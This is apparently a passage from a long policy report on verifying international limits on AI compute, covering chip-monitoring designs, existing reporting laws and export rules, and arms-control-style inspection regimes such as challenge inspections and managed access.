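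The two designs fit together fairly well, since Cankaya's system could do the monitoring that Scher's agreement requires inside facilities and replace some of the inspectors' work. Cankaya's targets are for installation to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 percent. For 5 million H100s at 2025 prices, 1 percent would be about $1.6 billion. Nobody has built the whole system yet. The two proposals differ on what evidence is enough. Scher's main limit is on total training FLOP, but Cankaya believes that verifying totals alone would not catch covert development and wants evidence that can identify every computation.

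No rival states have tested either design. A trial inside one friendly company would show whether the equipment works, but not how well it resists a government trying to defeat it.

### Why a fixed ceiling weakens over time

Even a perfectly enforced ceiling limits AI less each year, because developers learn to do more with the same chips. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of $a$ each year, the recovery formula applies with $a$ in place of $g$. At $a = 2$, a state that has lost half its chips can match its old results after 12 months without buying more. At $a = 1.5$, it takes about 20 months. To keep the limit equally tight at $a = 2$, the parties would have to lower a ceiling of 5 million to 2.5 million after one year and 1.25 million after two.

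The H100-equivalent also becomes a less reliable unit over time. Epoch AI estimates that in one year, computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6, while the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, grew by a factor of 4.6. Each H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. A party that replaced old chips with newer ones could stay at its ceiling and still run many more agents.

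Some of the gains may end up on hardware that no agreement would cover. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced AI by a year or less. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* also predicts that smaller, cheaper models will soon match today's best ones. But that trend comes from a period of rapid growth in compute. Developers often train small models on the output of large ones, so small models might improve more slowly if the large ones stopped improving.

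A cut should also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. According to media reports cited by Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 did not go to serving users or to training runs, so experiments were probably its main use. But under a ceiling on total compute, a state could still protect its research by taking chips away from customers instead.

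Scher and colleagues would also prohibit some AI research and allow the training thresholds to be changed later. They would enforce the research ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Compliance with the ban is much harder to verify than a chip count, since developing a useful idea may take only a few people and a small experiment. They acknowledge that advances in AI methods could make their agreement less effective.

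Distributed training, in which chips at separate sites work on one model, makes small undeclared sites more useful and undermines any rule that exempts small clusters from monitoring. Under Scher's agreement, for example, 1,000 groups of 16 H100s could each stay outside the monitored facilities. Together they could complete a prohibited run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 18 hours if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster, or in about a week at a tenth of that efficiency. Distributed training has no direct effect on a cap on total holdings, because it doesn't add to a party's compute.

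Scher and Thiergart expect a state breaking a ban on large training runs to spread the work out this way, even if a single large data center would be faster. They conclude that verifiers may have to monitor fairly small sites too, which is another reason to track chips instead of data centers.

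## What do companies and governments already report about AI compute?

Tracking every chip would require regular reports from chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers. Many of these companies already report to governments, but legislators designed those reports to manage dangerous models, save electricity or keep American chips away from China. None of the main laws requires owners to list all their AI chips.

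### Laws about models

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. A cluster of 10,000 H100s working at half their peak 8-bit rate would reach the threshold in about 12 days.

The developer also has to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, on request. The documentation includes the total training compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office could use the compute and training time to estimate how much hardware a particular run used. For example, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP that took 30 days needed about 3,900 H100s at half their peak rate. The estimate would leave out chips that the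 developer was using for anything else or renting out.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months.

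New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law requires an outside audit, although SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. Both states use compute only to decide which companies the law applies to, so a company above the threshold doesn't have to report how many chips it owns.

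China has also required filings since 2022 from companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion. They must file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching the service. Rules from 2023 extended the filing requirement, along with a security assessment, to public generative AI services with the same potential influence. The company describes the service and the type of algorithm and submits a self-assessment. These filings help officials control the content that AI services show the public, and they don't cover the company's compute holdings.

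### Laws about data centers

EU energy-efficiency rules require reporting that is more directly about hardware. Any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report annually on things like its energy use, water use, floor area and server capacity. At roughly one kilowatt per H100, that threshold equals about 500 chips, so the rules cover sites about one-twentieth the size of the 10-megawatt ones that satellites can find. But operators don't report how many AI chips they have, and data centers used only for defense and civil protection are exempt. The Commission publishes combined figures and keeps reports on individual sites confidential.

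Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent much of their overseas compute, plans to require reporting on the chips themselves. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that companies planning data centers there would have to disclose who operates each site, where it is, and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the kind of AI chip Nvidia sells) they are bringing into the country, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Later that month he said the disclosure requirement would apply only to GPUs under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to introduce a data center bill in parliament in 2027.

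The ministry did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that this was understandable, because operators had never had to disclose this information and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators may not know who uses the machines in their buildings. A colocation company supplies the building, power and cooling, and its customers install their own machines and may rent them to somebody else.

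Malaysia would also collect figures on electricity use. Tom's Hardware objects in *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* that chips' real power draw varies and that the plan lacks physical audits. A site drawing 10 megawatts could have 10,000 chips using one kilowatt each or 12,500 using 800 watts each, so an operator with 12,500 chips could declare only 10,000 without its electricity use looking unusual.

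### The US reports that ended in 2025

The United States once went further than any of these laws. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, companies had to tell the federal government about every large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and total computing power. They also had to report on the training of very large models. The order defined a large cluster as machines in a single data center, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical peak of at least $10^{20}$ operations per second. About 50,000 H100s reach that peak at 8-bit precision.

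A company could therefore have owned ten separate clusters of 40,000 H100s and reported none of them. The threshold made sense for finding sites where someone could train a dangerous model, but it would have left large gaps in a national count. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report every quarter. It never finalised the proposal, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

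### The US chip rule of November 2026

The newest reporting duties are part of an export control, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, three days after its release. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued it to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy.

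Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or will do so. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the threshold in H100s is

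$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 758$$

ChinaTalk gives about 760. The threshold of the 2023 order was more than 60 times higher.

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt, on condition that the exporter files monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report is due by the first business day of the following month and has to give:

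- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parent companies
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number and export control classification
- its total processing performance
- the quantity and the transaction date

This is close to what a verifier would want to know about a shipment. A verifier can convert the performance figure directly into H100-equivalents. If an exporter reports 10,000 chips rated at 39,600 each, the shipment comes to about 25,000 H100-equivalents. The main omission is serial numbers, which a verifier would need to match the shipment with particular chips in a data center.

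The reports cover only a small part of the trade, though. An exporter doesn't file one for a sale to a data center in Texas, or for most sales to Europe and Japan. BIS learns about some other sales from license applications, but these show what a company hopes to buy, which can differ greatly from what it gets. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned all the applications without acting on them.

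### Checks on customers

Exporters must also obtain information about how each foreign data center they supply checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. They must be able to show this information to BIS. Law firms differ on what happens if the data center refuses to answer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) takes the rule to mean that BIS will presume the exporter knew about a prohibited use. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a refusal as a red flag that the exporter has to resolve before going ahead. On either reading, an exporter that ships anyway takes a serious legal risk.

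The license requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center later starts renting more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies, whoever has the chips needs a license, even if they took no part in the original sale, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. This is one of the few existing rules that require someone to contact a government when the use of a chip changes.

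Sites count together if their operator has linked them to work as one pool of computing power. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. If BIS accepts such arrangements, ten unlinked sites that each rent 700 H100s to Chinese customers could stay below the threshold, although together they provide 7,000. This kind of threshold is not useful for a cap on total holdings.

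Another exemption lets data centers serve Chinese companies without a license if the chips are used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose the next video in a social media feed, and the supplier files a report with BIS. This could cover a lot of hardware. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centers in Johor with likely Chinese tenants, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The same chips could train a language model, and ChinaTalk points out that BIS alone decides how to verify that they don't.

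BIS may also fail to enforce the rule, or have trouble defending it in court. ChinaTalk considers enforcement uncertain because, a week after the release, President Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating chief executive Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over chip diversion and espionage. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that export controls did not apply to providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it was unsure it already had that power.

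### Voluntary promises and the US-China channel

AI companies have also made promises that are not legally binding. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord that the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditor makes the accord stricter than the state laws in one respect. The published commitments concern how companies manage AI and don't include disclosing their chips.

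The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with a binding law, the AI Act. A developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

Governments report even less to each other. The United States and China announced an incident channel and a dialogue in September 2026, but these don't commit either country to disclose how much compute it has. Like the 1988 agreement on missile launches, the incident channel could be useful to both governments even if they never agreed on a cut.

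### What a cut would need

This table compares the reporting duties with seven kinds of information that verifiers would need. "No" means the duty doesn't routinely produce the information, even if a regulator could ask for it in an investigation.

| Duty | Chip count | Type | Owner | Location | Transfers | Removal | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No | No | No | No | No | Training FLOP of large models |
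| EU energy reports | No | No | Of the data center | Yes | No | No | No |
| California and New York laws | No | No | No | No | No | No | Risks and incidents |
| US monthly chip reports | Per shipment | Yes | Yes | Destination | Some exports | No | No |
| US customer checks | No | No | Of the customers | No | No | No | Who rents the compute |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Only as total capacity | No | Yes | Yes | New clusters | No | Large training runs |
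| Malaysia's planned law | US-controlled chips | No | Operator | Yes | Imports | No | No |
| China's filings | No | No | No | No | No | No | Type of service |
| US-China incident channel | No | No | No | No | No | No | Incidents |

Nobody has to report removing a chip, which makes sense because scrapping an old server threatens neither safety nor export controls. Under a cut in compute, however, owners would have to account for every missing chip, because it could be broken, in storage or on its way to a secret site.

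The reporting requirements that cover chips mostly record new shipments. Adding up the monthly shipments would show how many chips a set of buyers had received since November 2026, but not how many they had before. That might be enough to verify a limit on growth, but not a 50 percent cut.

Ordinary domestic sales are probably the largest gap in reporting. An American chip designer can deliver 100,000 chips to an American cloud company without either filing any of the reports in the table. China's published filing rules leave the same gap when a Chinese company buys from Huawei. As the main parties to an agreement, the United States and China would each need to create a national chip register before making a reliable declaration.

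If a country's compute grows by a factor of 2.7 a year, it grows by about 9 percent between monthly reports and by 170 percent between annual ones. The monthly deadline in the US chip rule would therefore be a better model for a compute agreement than the EU's yearly energy reports.

### Reports to the public, a regulator and a rival

Even a complete national register would be of limited use to the other side, because a report's value depends on who receives it. Anyone can compare companies' published safety frameworks with other evidence, but companies say less in public than in private, and what they do say may be flattering. Companies have reason to exaggerate their compute to investors, while owners of chips under a ceiling have reason to understate it.

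Companies' public disclosures can help check governments' declarations. Amazon has publicly disclosed that it has 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. If the US government later declared only 1 million for Amazon, and the company had not scrapped or sold any, Chinese officials would have reason to ask about the other 400,000.

A domestic regulator gets more detailed figures than companies publish, and they should be more accurate because it can demand documents, interview staff and fine a company that lies. In return, it usually has to protect business secrets, and US law generally keeps export control filings confidential. Governments would therefore probably need new legislation to share chip inventories with a foreign power.

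A rival state also has to consider whether the regulator is honest. Suppose companies truthfully report 10 million chips to their own government, which then declares 9 million. The domestic reporting system has worked, but the rival has received a false total. An audit that the same government supervises would not reassure the rival, which would need access to the companies' original records or a way to count some of the chips itself.

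### Proposals for more reporting, and objections to them

The think tank IFP has made 23 recommendations for preparing to manage the risks of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. Several would increase transparency. IFP wants AI companies and industry bodies to publish information about trends and risks in this automation, and Congress to protect whistleblowers and require transparency about incidents and how companies manage the risks. It also recommends that BIS keep track of sales of US chips.

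Only the last of these would help much with a baseline. A public report on how much of its research a company has automated could show whether a slowdown was needed, but wouldn't show whether a country had given up its chips. By "pacing", IFP means setting thresholds for risky research and encouraging any company that crosses one to move chips and staff to safety work or to serving customers. It is not proposing a cut in compute, so any checks would have to cover what the chips are doing.

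IFP's other recommendations would strengthen the US government's ability to carry out verification. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that works with AI companies, would get at least $84 million a year and help lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would develop verification technology, set up test sites and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor another country's compute without its cooperation. The US government would also use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, as well as to discuss incidents.

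Cost is one objection to more reporting, but most of the burden of chip export rules comes from licenses and from investigating customers. Holland & Knight says the November chip rule creates a significant compliance burden for chip designers, exporters and cloud companies, among others. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred more license applications a year and that its processing times have risen steeply. Sending a regulator a monthly list of chips should be much cheaper for a large cloud company, which already tracks its own chips for accounting and maintenance. Small owners and colocation companies would find it harder.

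Secrecy is a more serious problem. Competitors could use a chip inventory to see how much a company is investing in AI, and a foreign military could use it to see which buildings matter most. Tan suggests that Malaysia set up a secure and confidential way to report, so that officials can identify the affected sites without exposing commercial information. This would work for a domestic regulator, but to verify a cut, a rival state would also receive the reports. Governments could send the rival only national totals, as the EU publishes only combined energy figures, but the rival couldn't check a total against any particular building.

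IFP itself warns against a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused or that disadvantages more cautious companies and countries. A register of every large cluster carries both risks. A government could use it to pressure companies it dislikes, and a country that published its register without getting one in return would give its rival intelligence.

The most common objection to routine reporting is that people who break the rules also lie on forms. According to ChinaTalk, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation. At $35,000 each, $7.5 billion would buy over 200,000 H100s. Megaspeed says it takes its duties under US export controls extremely seriously. If Chinese companies used the chips, as suspected, sales records would still have shown a legitimate buyer in a permitted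 country. When reporters asked about Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Johari said that if it had bought the GPUs for its own data centers, he couldn't see what law he would use to investigate.

Still, a reporting duty makes it an offense for a company to stay silent about, say, 50,000 chips. A regulator can then punish the omission, and a whistleblower can document it. This is a good reason to require reports from companies that answer to a court. It is a weaker reason when a government has decided to hide chips, because the government controls the regulator and can prosecute the whistleblower.

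## Should intrusive checks be limited to the cuts?

A rival that distrusts a government won't accept its reports alone, so an agreed cut needs some intrusive checks. The narrowest rule would let inspectors see only the chips that a party is giving up. In the running example, they would watch the state destroy 5 million of its 10 million chips and then leave. The other side would rely on reports, satellites and intelligence for everything else.

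### The case for stopping at the shredder

Inspectors who see only discarded chips don't see which models the owner trains, which customers rent the remaining chips, or which halls do military work. But an American team testing discarded Huawei chips, for example, would learn how fast they are, and the inspected state would be keeping others of the same type.

The duty is also easy to define with a list of serial numbers, a place and a date. A rule that lets chips serve customers but not develop new models is much harder to write, because the parties have to agree on what counts as development and revise the definition as methods change. Inspectors' access can also end when removal ends. Security officials may accept foreign inspectors for a year more readily than permanently, because a permanent presence would give a rival's intelligence service much longer to recruit staff and learn a site's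 routines.

Some advocates of a US-Chinese deal apply similar reasoning to the choice of commitment. They argue that at least one kind of agreement to slow AI is easy to verify, though critics often say none could be. Under this agreement, each country destroys a fraction of its chips once AI reaches an agreed level of capability. The advocates admit that this is probably worse than a well-executed broader agreement, which would let the same chips do safety research or ordinary commercial work. But checking that a working chip isn't advancing AI is much harder than checking that a chip has been destroyed.

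Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe a similar option from the years between the world wars. Governments could not easily limit mechanised armies, because factories that made civilian vehicles could switch to military ones. They could in principle have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to verify but would have left the civilian economy without cars and trucks. Destroying half of a country's AI chips is less drastic, but it also gives up civilian benefits to make verification easier.

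The proposal depends on an accurate baseline. Its advocates expect each side's intelligence agencies to estimate the other's total to within 5 percent, partly because nobody has had much reason to hide chips so far. That looks optimistic, given that estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Any undercount also matters more as the cut gets deeper.

### What inspectors at the shredder would miss

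Inspectors at the removal site would see no undeclared chips, replacements or prohibited use, which is the main argument for giving them wider access.

But permanent access to data centers is a poor remedy for the first two problems. Most undeclared chips would be outside the declared sites, so inspectors could spend years at those sites without finding them. One exception is chips in a hidden room at a declared site. To find such rooms, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the building with its design, including through visits during construction, before the owner installs anything secret. Replacement chips are easiest to catch at the packaging plants, before they reach a data center.

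Verifiers can also check declared chips without entering the building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspections as invasive, but not remote checks of chips' locations. It places video tours directed by an auditor between the two, along with random return requests, in which an owner has to send back particular chips at short notice.

For example, if verifiers drew 300 serial numbers at random from the state's 5 million remaining chips, the state might have a week to deliver those chips to a neutral laboratory. If it had secretly passed 1 percent of its chips to an ally, the sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The state would struggle to produce that chip in time unless the ally sent it back. The method is new. It can't find chips that nobody declared, and a state could fetch a chip from a secret site as easily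 as from a declared one.

None of these methods detects prohibited use, which still requires evidence from the computing itself.

### Why more access can prevent an agreement

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control often fails because access wide enough to catch cheating can also reveal too much. A workable agreement has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, which they call the transparency requirement. Under the security requirement, it must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible when deterring cheating takes more access than the security requirement allows.

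Their model makes the first requirement precise. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a state will not cheat in secret if

$$\left[\lambda + (1-\lambda)\tau\right]S \;\geq\; \lambda G - k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds in a given period, and $\tau$ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. $S$ is the value that the agreement creates, which the cheater loses if discovered. $G$ is the gain from success, and $k$ is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected punishment. It includes punishment for every successful attempt because success becomes obvious in the model, as when a state shows off a new weapon.

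With invented values of $\lambda = 0.2$, $S = 10$, $G = 30$ and $k = 1$, monitoring has to catch at least 37.5 percent of unfinished attempts. If the gain rises to 40, it has to catch 62.5 percent. If the state could safely allow only enough access to catch 50 percent, an agreement would be possible in the first case but not the second.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the parties could always reach an agreement by allowing more inspections, however tempting it was to cheat. On this theory, the obstacle to arms control is what else inspectors would learn, rather than distrust alone.

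Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons programs and protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. He had suspended his weapons programs by 1996, but American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Officials could easily misread a refusal to open a data center in the same way.

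The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can reduce the conflict. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile facilities, then realised it could not accept them at its own plants. It later proposed access to just one production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Everyone understood that some violations could escape these checks.

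Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves and judge how severe the conflict was by what officials believed at the time. Those beliefs can change even when the technology doesn't. Soviet leaders became more willing to accept inspections partly because they concluded that their military was hiding waste and incompetence, not vital secrets. The theory is therefore better at explaining why officials refuse access than at predicting which agreements they will accept.

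### How serious the problem is for AI

The theory has mixed implications for compute. AI chips have both civilian and military uses, so verifiers need more access to tell permitted work from prohibited work. But Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous at sites that belong to civilian companies and have no security role, which describes many commercial data centers but not an intelligence agency's cluster.

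According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of an intrusion depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond compliance, and how much the other side already knows. By these criteria, counting the chips at a large commercial site should be tolerable, because outsiders can already estimate the site's capacity from satellite images and public documents. Reading the code that runs there would reveal far more.

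Even a chip count can be sensitive if it shows a military's opponents where its chips are. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI chips away from other secret equipment. They also want research on data centers in containers, which inspectors could verify before the owner moved them to an undisclosed place and monitor afterward. To verify a ceiling, the monitoring would have to show whether anyone had added chips since the container left. They expect states can find workable compromises for most of the agreements they studied.

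Daley (2026) is more pessimistic in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the national security site War on the Rocks. Daley's example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor all training runs above a certain size, with no cut in chips. Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the first state more afraid of spying.

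Better technology can make the loop worse. An AI system that finds hidden training runs in monitoring data could also infer from the same data how often a company runs experiments or where a country is short of chips. Anyone who hands over data also has to consider what future systems might extract from it.

This part of the argument applies only weakly to destroying chips. A list of serial numbers from shredded chips will probably reveal little more in ten years than it does today. Monthly counts for each building reveal more, because they show where a country is expanding. Logs of power use and network traffic reveal even more. Daley's argument is therefore a reason to prefer commitments that need little data to verify.

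The political part applies to any cut, because an opponent can always claim there is another warehouse. Daley recalls the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

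### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection gives a party access to a site it suspects, without permanent access to all the others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes such inspections, modelled on those for chemical weapons, for facilities suspected of exceeding a compute limit.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the accusing government names the site and explains its concern. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. No inspector may be a citizen of either country, although the accuser can send an observer. If the host objects to the proposed boundary of the inspection, the two sides negotiate, but the host must provide access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

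This timetable would be too slow for chips. The host doesn't have to start recording departing vehicles until 12 hours after the inspectors land, so it can have 24 hours after learning the location to move things out unrecorded. A site with 5,000 chips has about 625 servers, which a few dozen trucks could remove. Inspectors can also sample for chemical traces, but chips leave none. They might find only an empty hall with far more cooling equipment than it needs. A compute agreement would need shorter deadlines, and cameras or guards at the exits almost immediately.

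The success of challenge inspections depends heavily on the quality of the leads. If one suspect site in 20 has hidden chips, three inspections have about a 14 percent chance of finding any, and seven have about a 30 percent chance. If half of the suspect sites have them, the chances are about 88 and 99 percent. In this example, better intelligence helps more than raising the number of inspections from three to seven.

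Governments may also hesitate to request an intrusive inspection, because a request is a formal accusation and the accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, considered a request after a chemical attack in Syria that killed about 43 people. In the subtitle, Greengarden called such a request "uncharted territory", although the convention had been in force for 23 years when the article was published.

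Blocking an inspection could be easy too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require the US-Chinese executive council to approve each challenge inspection. Under the draft, the council generally acts only by consensus, so unless negotiators made an exception, each country could veto an inspection of itself.

### Managed access

Under managed access, inspectors answer an agreed question while the host hides unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and admit only individual inspectors to the most sensitive areas. The host can also have inspectors choose a set number of buildings or rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern another way. Inspectors must start with the least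 intrusive methods they consider acceptable and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

At a data center, inspectors might need to check whether a building contains more than the 40,000 AI chips its owner declared. The host could turn off the screens and cover customers' names and the network equipment. Inspectors would walk through every hall to count the racks, then open a random sample to count the chips and check their serial numbers. They would leave with a total and a list of discrepancies. They would also have seen the size of the halls and the cooling system, but satellite images may already have shown much of that.

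If the host wanted to keep one room closed for military reasons, it would have to offer other evidence. For instance, a meter reading of 50 kilowatts would suggest that no more than about 50 H100s were running there. The reading would not rule out chips stored in boxes, so inspectors might also ask to look in from the doorway, which the convention mentions as one way to settle such doubts.

Other proposals limit what inspectors visit or examine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have inspectors visit only the largest clusters and suggests that they check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a similar approach for military drones, in which inspectors examine only the parts that AI must not control.

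Managed access suits a chip count because the host can hide nearly everything except the number of chips. It is much less suitable for checking how the chips are used, because logging off the computers to protect secrets also removes the evidence of what the chips were doing.

Daley argues for "filterability", which means separating the answer about compliance from all other information and letting the host verify what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of that other information in six narrow verification tasks. Daley considers it unproven that a whole monitoring system could achieve filterability against a hostile state.

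### Three access rules compared

Negotiators could give inspectors access only to removal sites, add challenge inspections elsewhere, or allow continuous access to every declared data center. The table shows what each rule would reveal and which breaches it would probably miss. The table leaves out evidence from intelligence agencies and chip factories, which could support any of the three rules.

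| Access rule | Missed under a one-time cut | Missed under a lasting ceiling | Missed under a restriction on use | What inspectors could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal sites only | Undeclared chips | Undeclared chips and all replacements | All prohibited work | Types and condition of discarded chips |
| Removal sites plus challenge inspections | Undeclared chips that nobody suspects | Excess chips that nobody suspects, or that the host moves in time | Work that ends before inspectors arrive or looks legitimate | Also the layout and capacity of suspect sites |
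| Continuous access to declared data centers | Undeclared chips elsewhere | Excess chips elsewhere | Work on undeclared chips, and work that looks legitimate | Capacity and expansion plans, and possibly models, code and customers |

For a one-time cut, access to removal sites covers almost everything that happens after the baseline. A few challenge inspections before and during the removal would help detect undeclared chips, but continuous access would add little. However, this commitment is easy to verify partly because it requires so little of the state, which, without a ceiling, could legally buy enough chips to return to its old level within months.

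A lasting ceiling needs checks that continue after the cuts, as they did under the CFE Treaty. Challenge inspections and monitoring of chip production would together cover the most likely breaches and leave most data centers undisturbed. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that physical inspections take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors could be stationed permanently at the gates of the largest sites if the parties wanted continuous evidence. Scher and Thiergart describe joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center, based on a method from START I, and estimate that it could be ready in less than two years. Existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. Inspectors could then tell when a company was expanding, but not what its models could do.

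The case for continuous access, whether by people or by devices, is strongest for a restriction on use, because challenge inspections could easily come too late. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can complete a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in little more than a day. Under the chemical weapons timetable, inspectors can be kept out for five days after the host learns which site they want to see.

The MIRI draft shows how much the parties might have to reveal. Before any training run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, the developer would have to let the agreement's technical staff examine all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. They could still remember what they had read, even though they could not take away data or storage devices.

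Even this access would miss work on chips outside the monitored sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that screens all prompts to AI models and all their responses to detect prohibited research. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, this screening would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. Restrictions on use therefore also need a good baseline and a way to investigate suspect sites.

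If states don't trust the monitoring, they could demand to see everything that runs on the chips. As a last resort, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a state might switch the chips off or disconnect them and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. The owner would then lose the income from running AI, which is the main economic reason to restrict the use of chips rather than destroy them.

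## How could routine reports and inspections work together?

If a government agreed to cut its AI compute, its own regulator would need chip data to enforce domestic law, and the other side would need it to check the cut. Negotiators could create a separate system for each purpose, or a single system in which companies' routine reports also count as evidence under the treaty.

### Separate systems or one

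With separate systems, companies report to their regulator on models, incidents and chips, and the rival sees only what is public. A different office prepares the treaty declarations. With a combined system, each company files one report on its chips. The regulator uses it, and the government passes the parts the treaty requires to the rival, whose inspectors can then test them on site.

Separate systems protect confidentiality better, because a company will tell its regulator more if it knows a foreign government won't read the answer. But a combined system needn't show the rival government everything. To check a cut, that government needs chip types, locations and serial numbers, not safety plans or customer lists.

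Even locations could stay secret until the rival picks a site to check. The state could give each site a code number and send the rival a list of the codes, each with the site's chip total and a hash that would expose any later change to its full record. The rival would pick 30 of 300 sites at random, and the state would reveal the addresses and serial numbers for only those 30. If 15 of the 300 records were false, the rival would have about an 80 percent chance of picking at least one, and the state could no longer correct it without being detected. Each draw would reduce the secrecy, though, and after ten such draws the rival would have learned the locations of about 65 percent of the sites.

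Separate reporting systems create more work and false discrepancies. Suppose the regulator counts chips on delivery, but the treaty requires counting them on installation. If a state receives 50,000 chips a month and takes two months to install them, its two totals will always differ by about 100,000, even if every report is honest.

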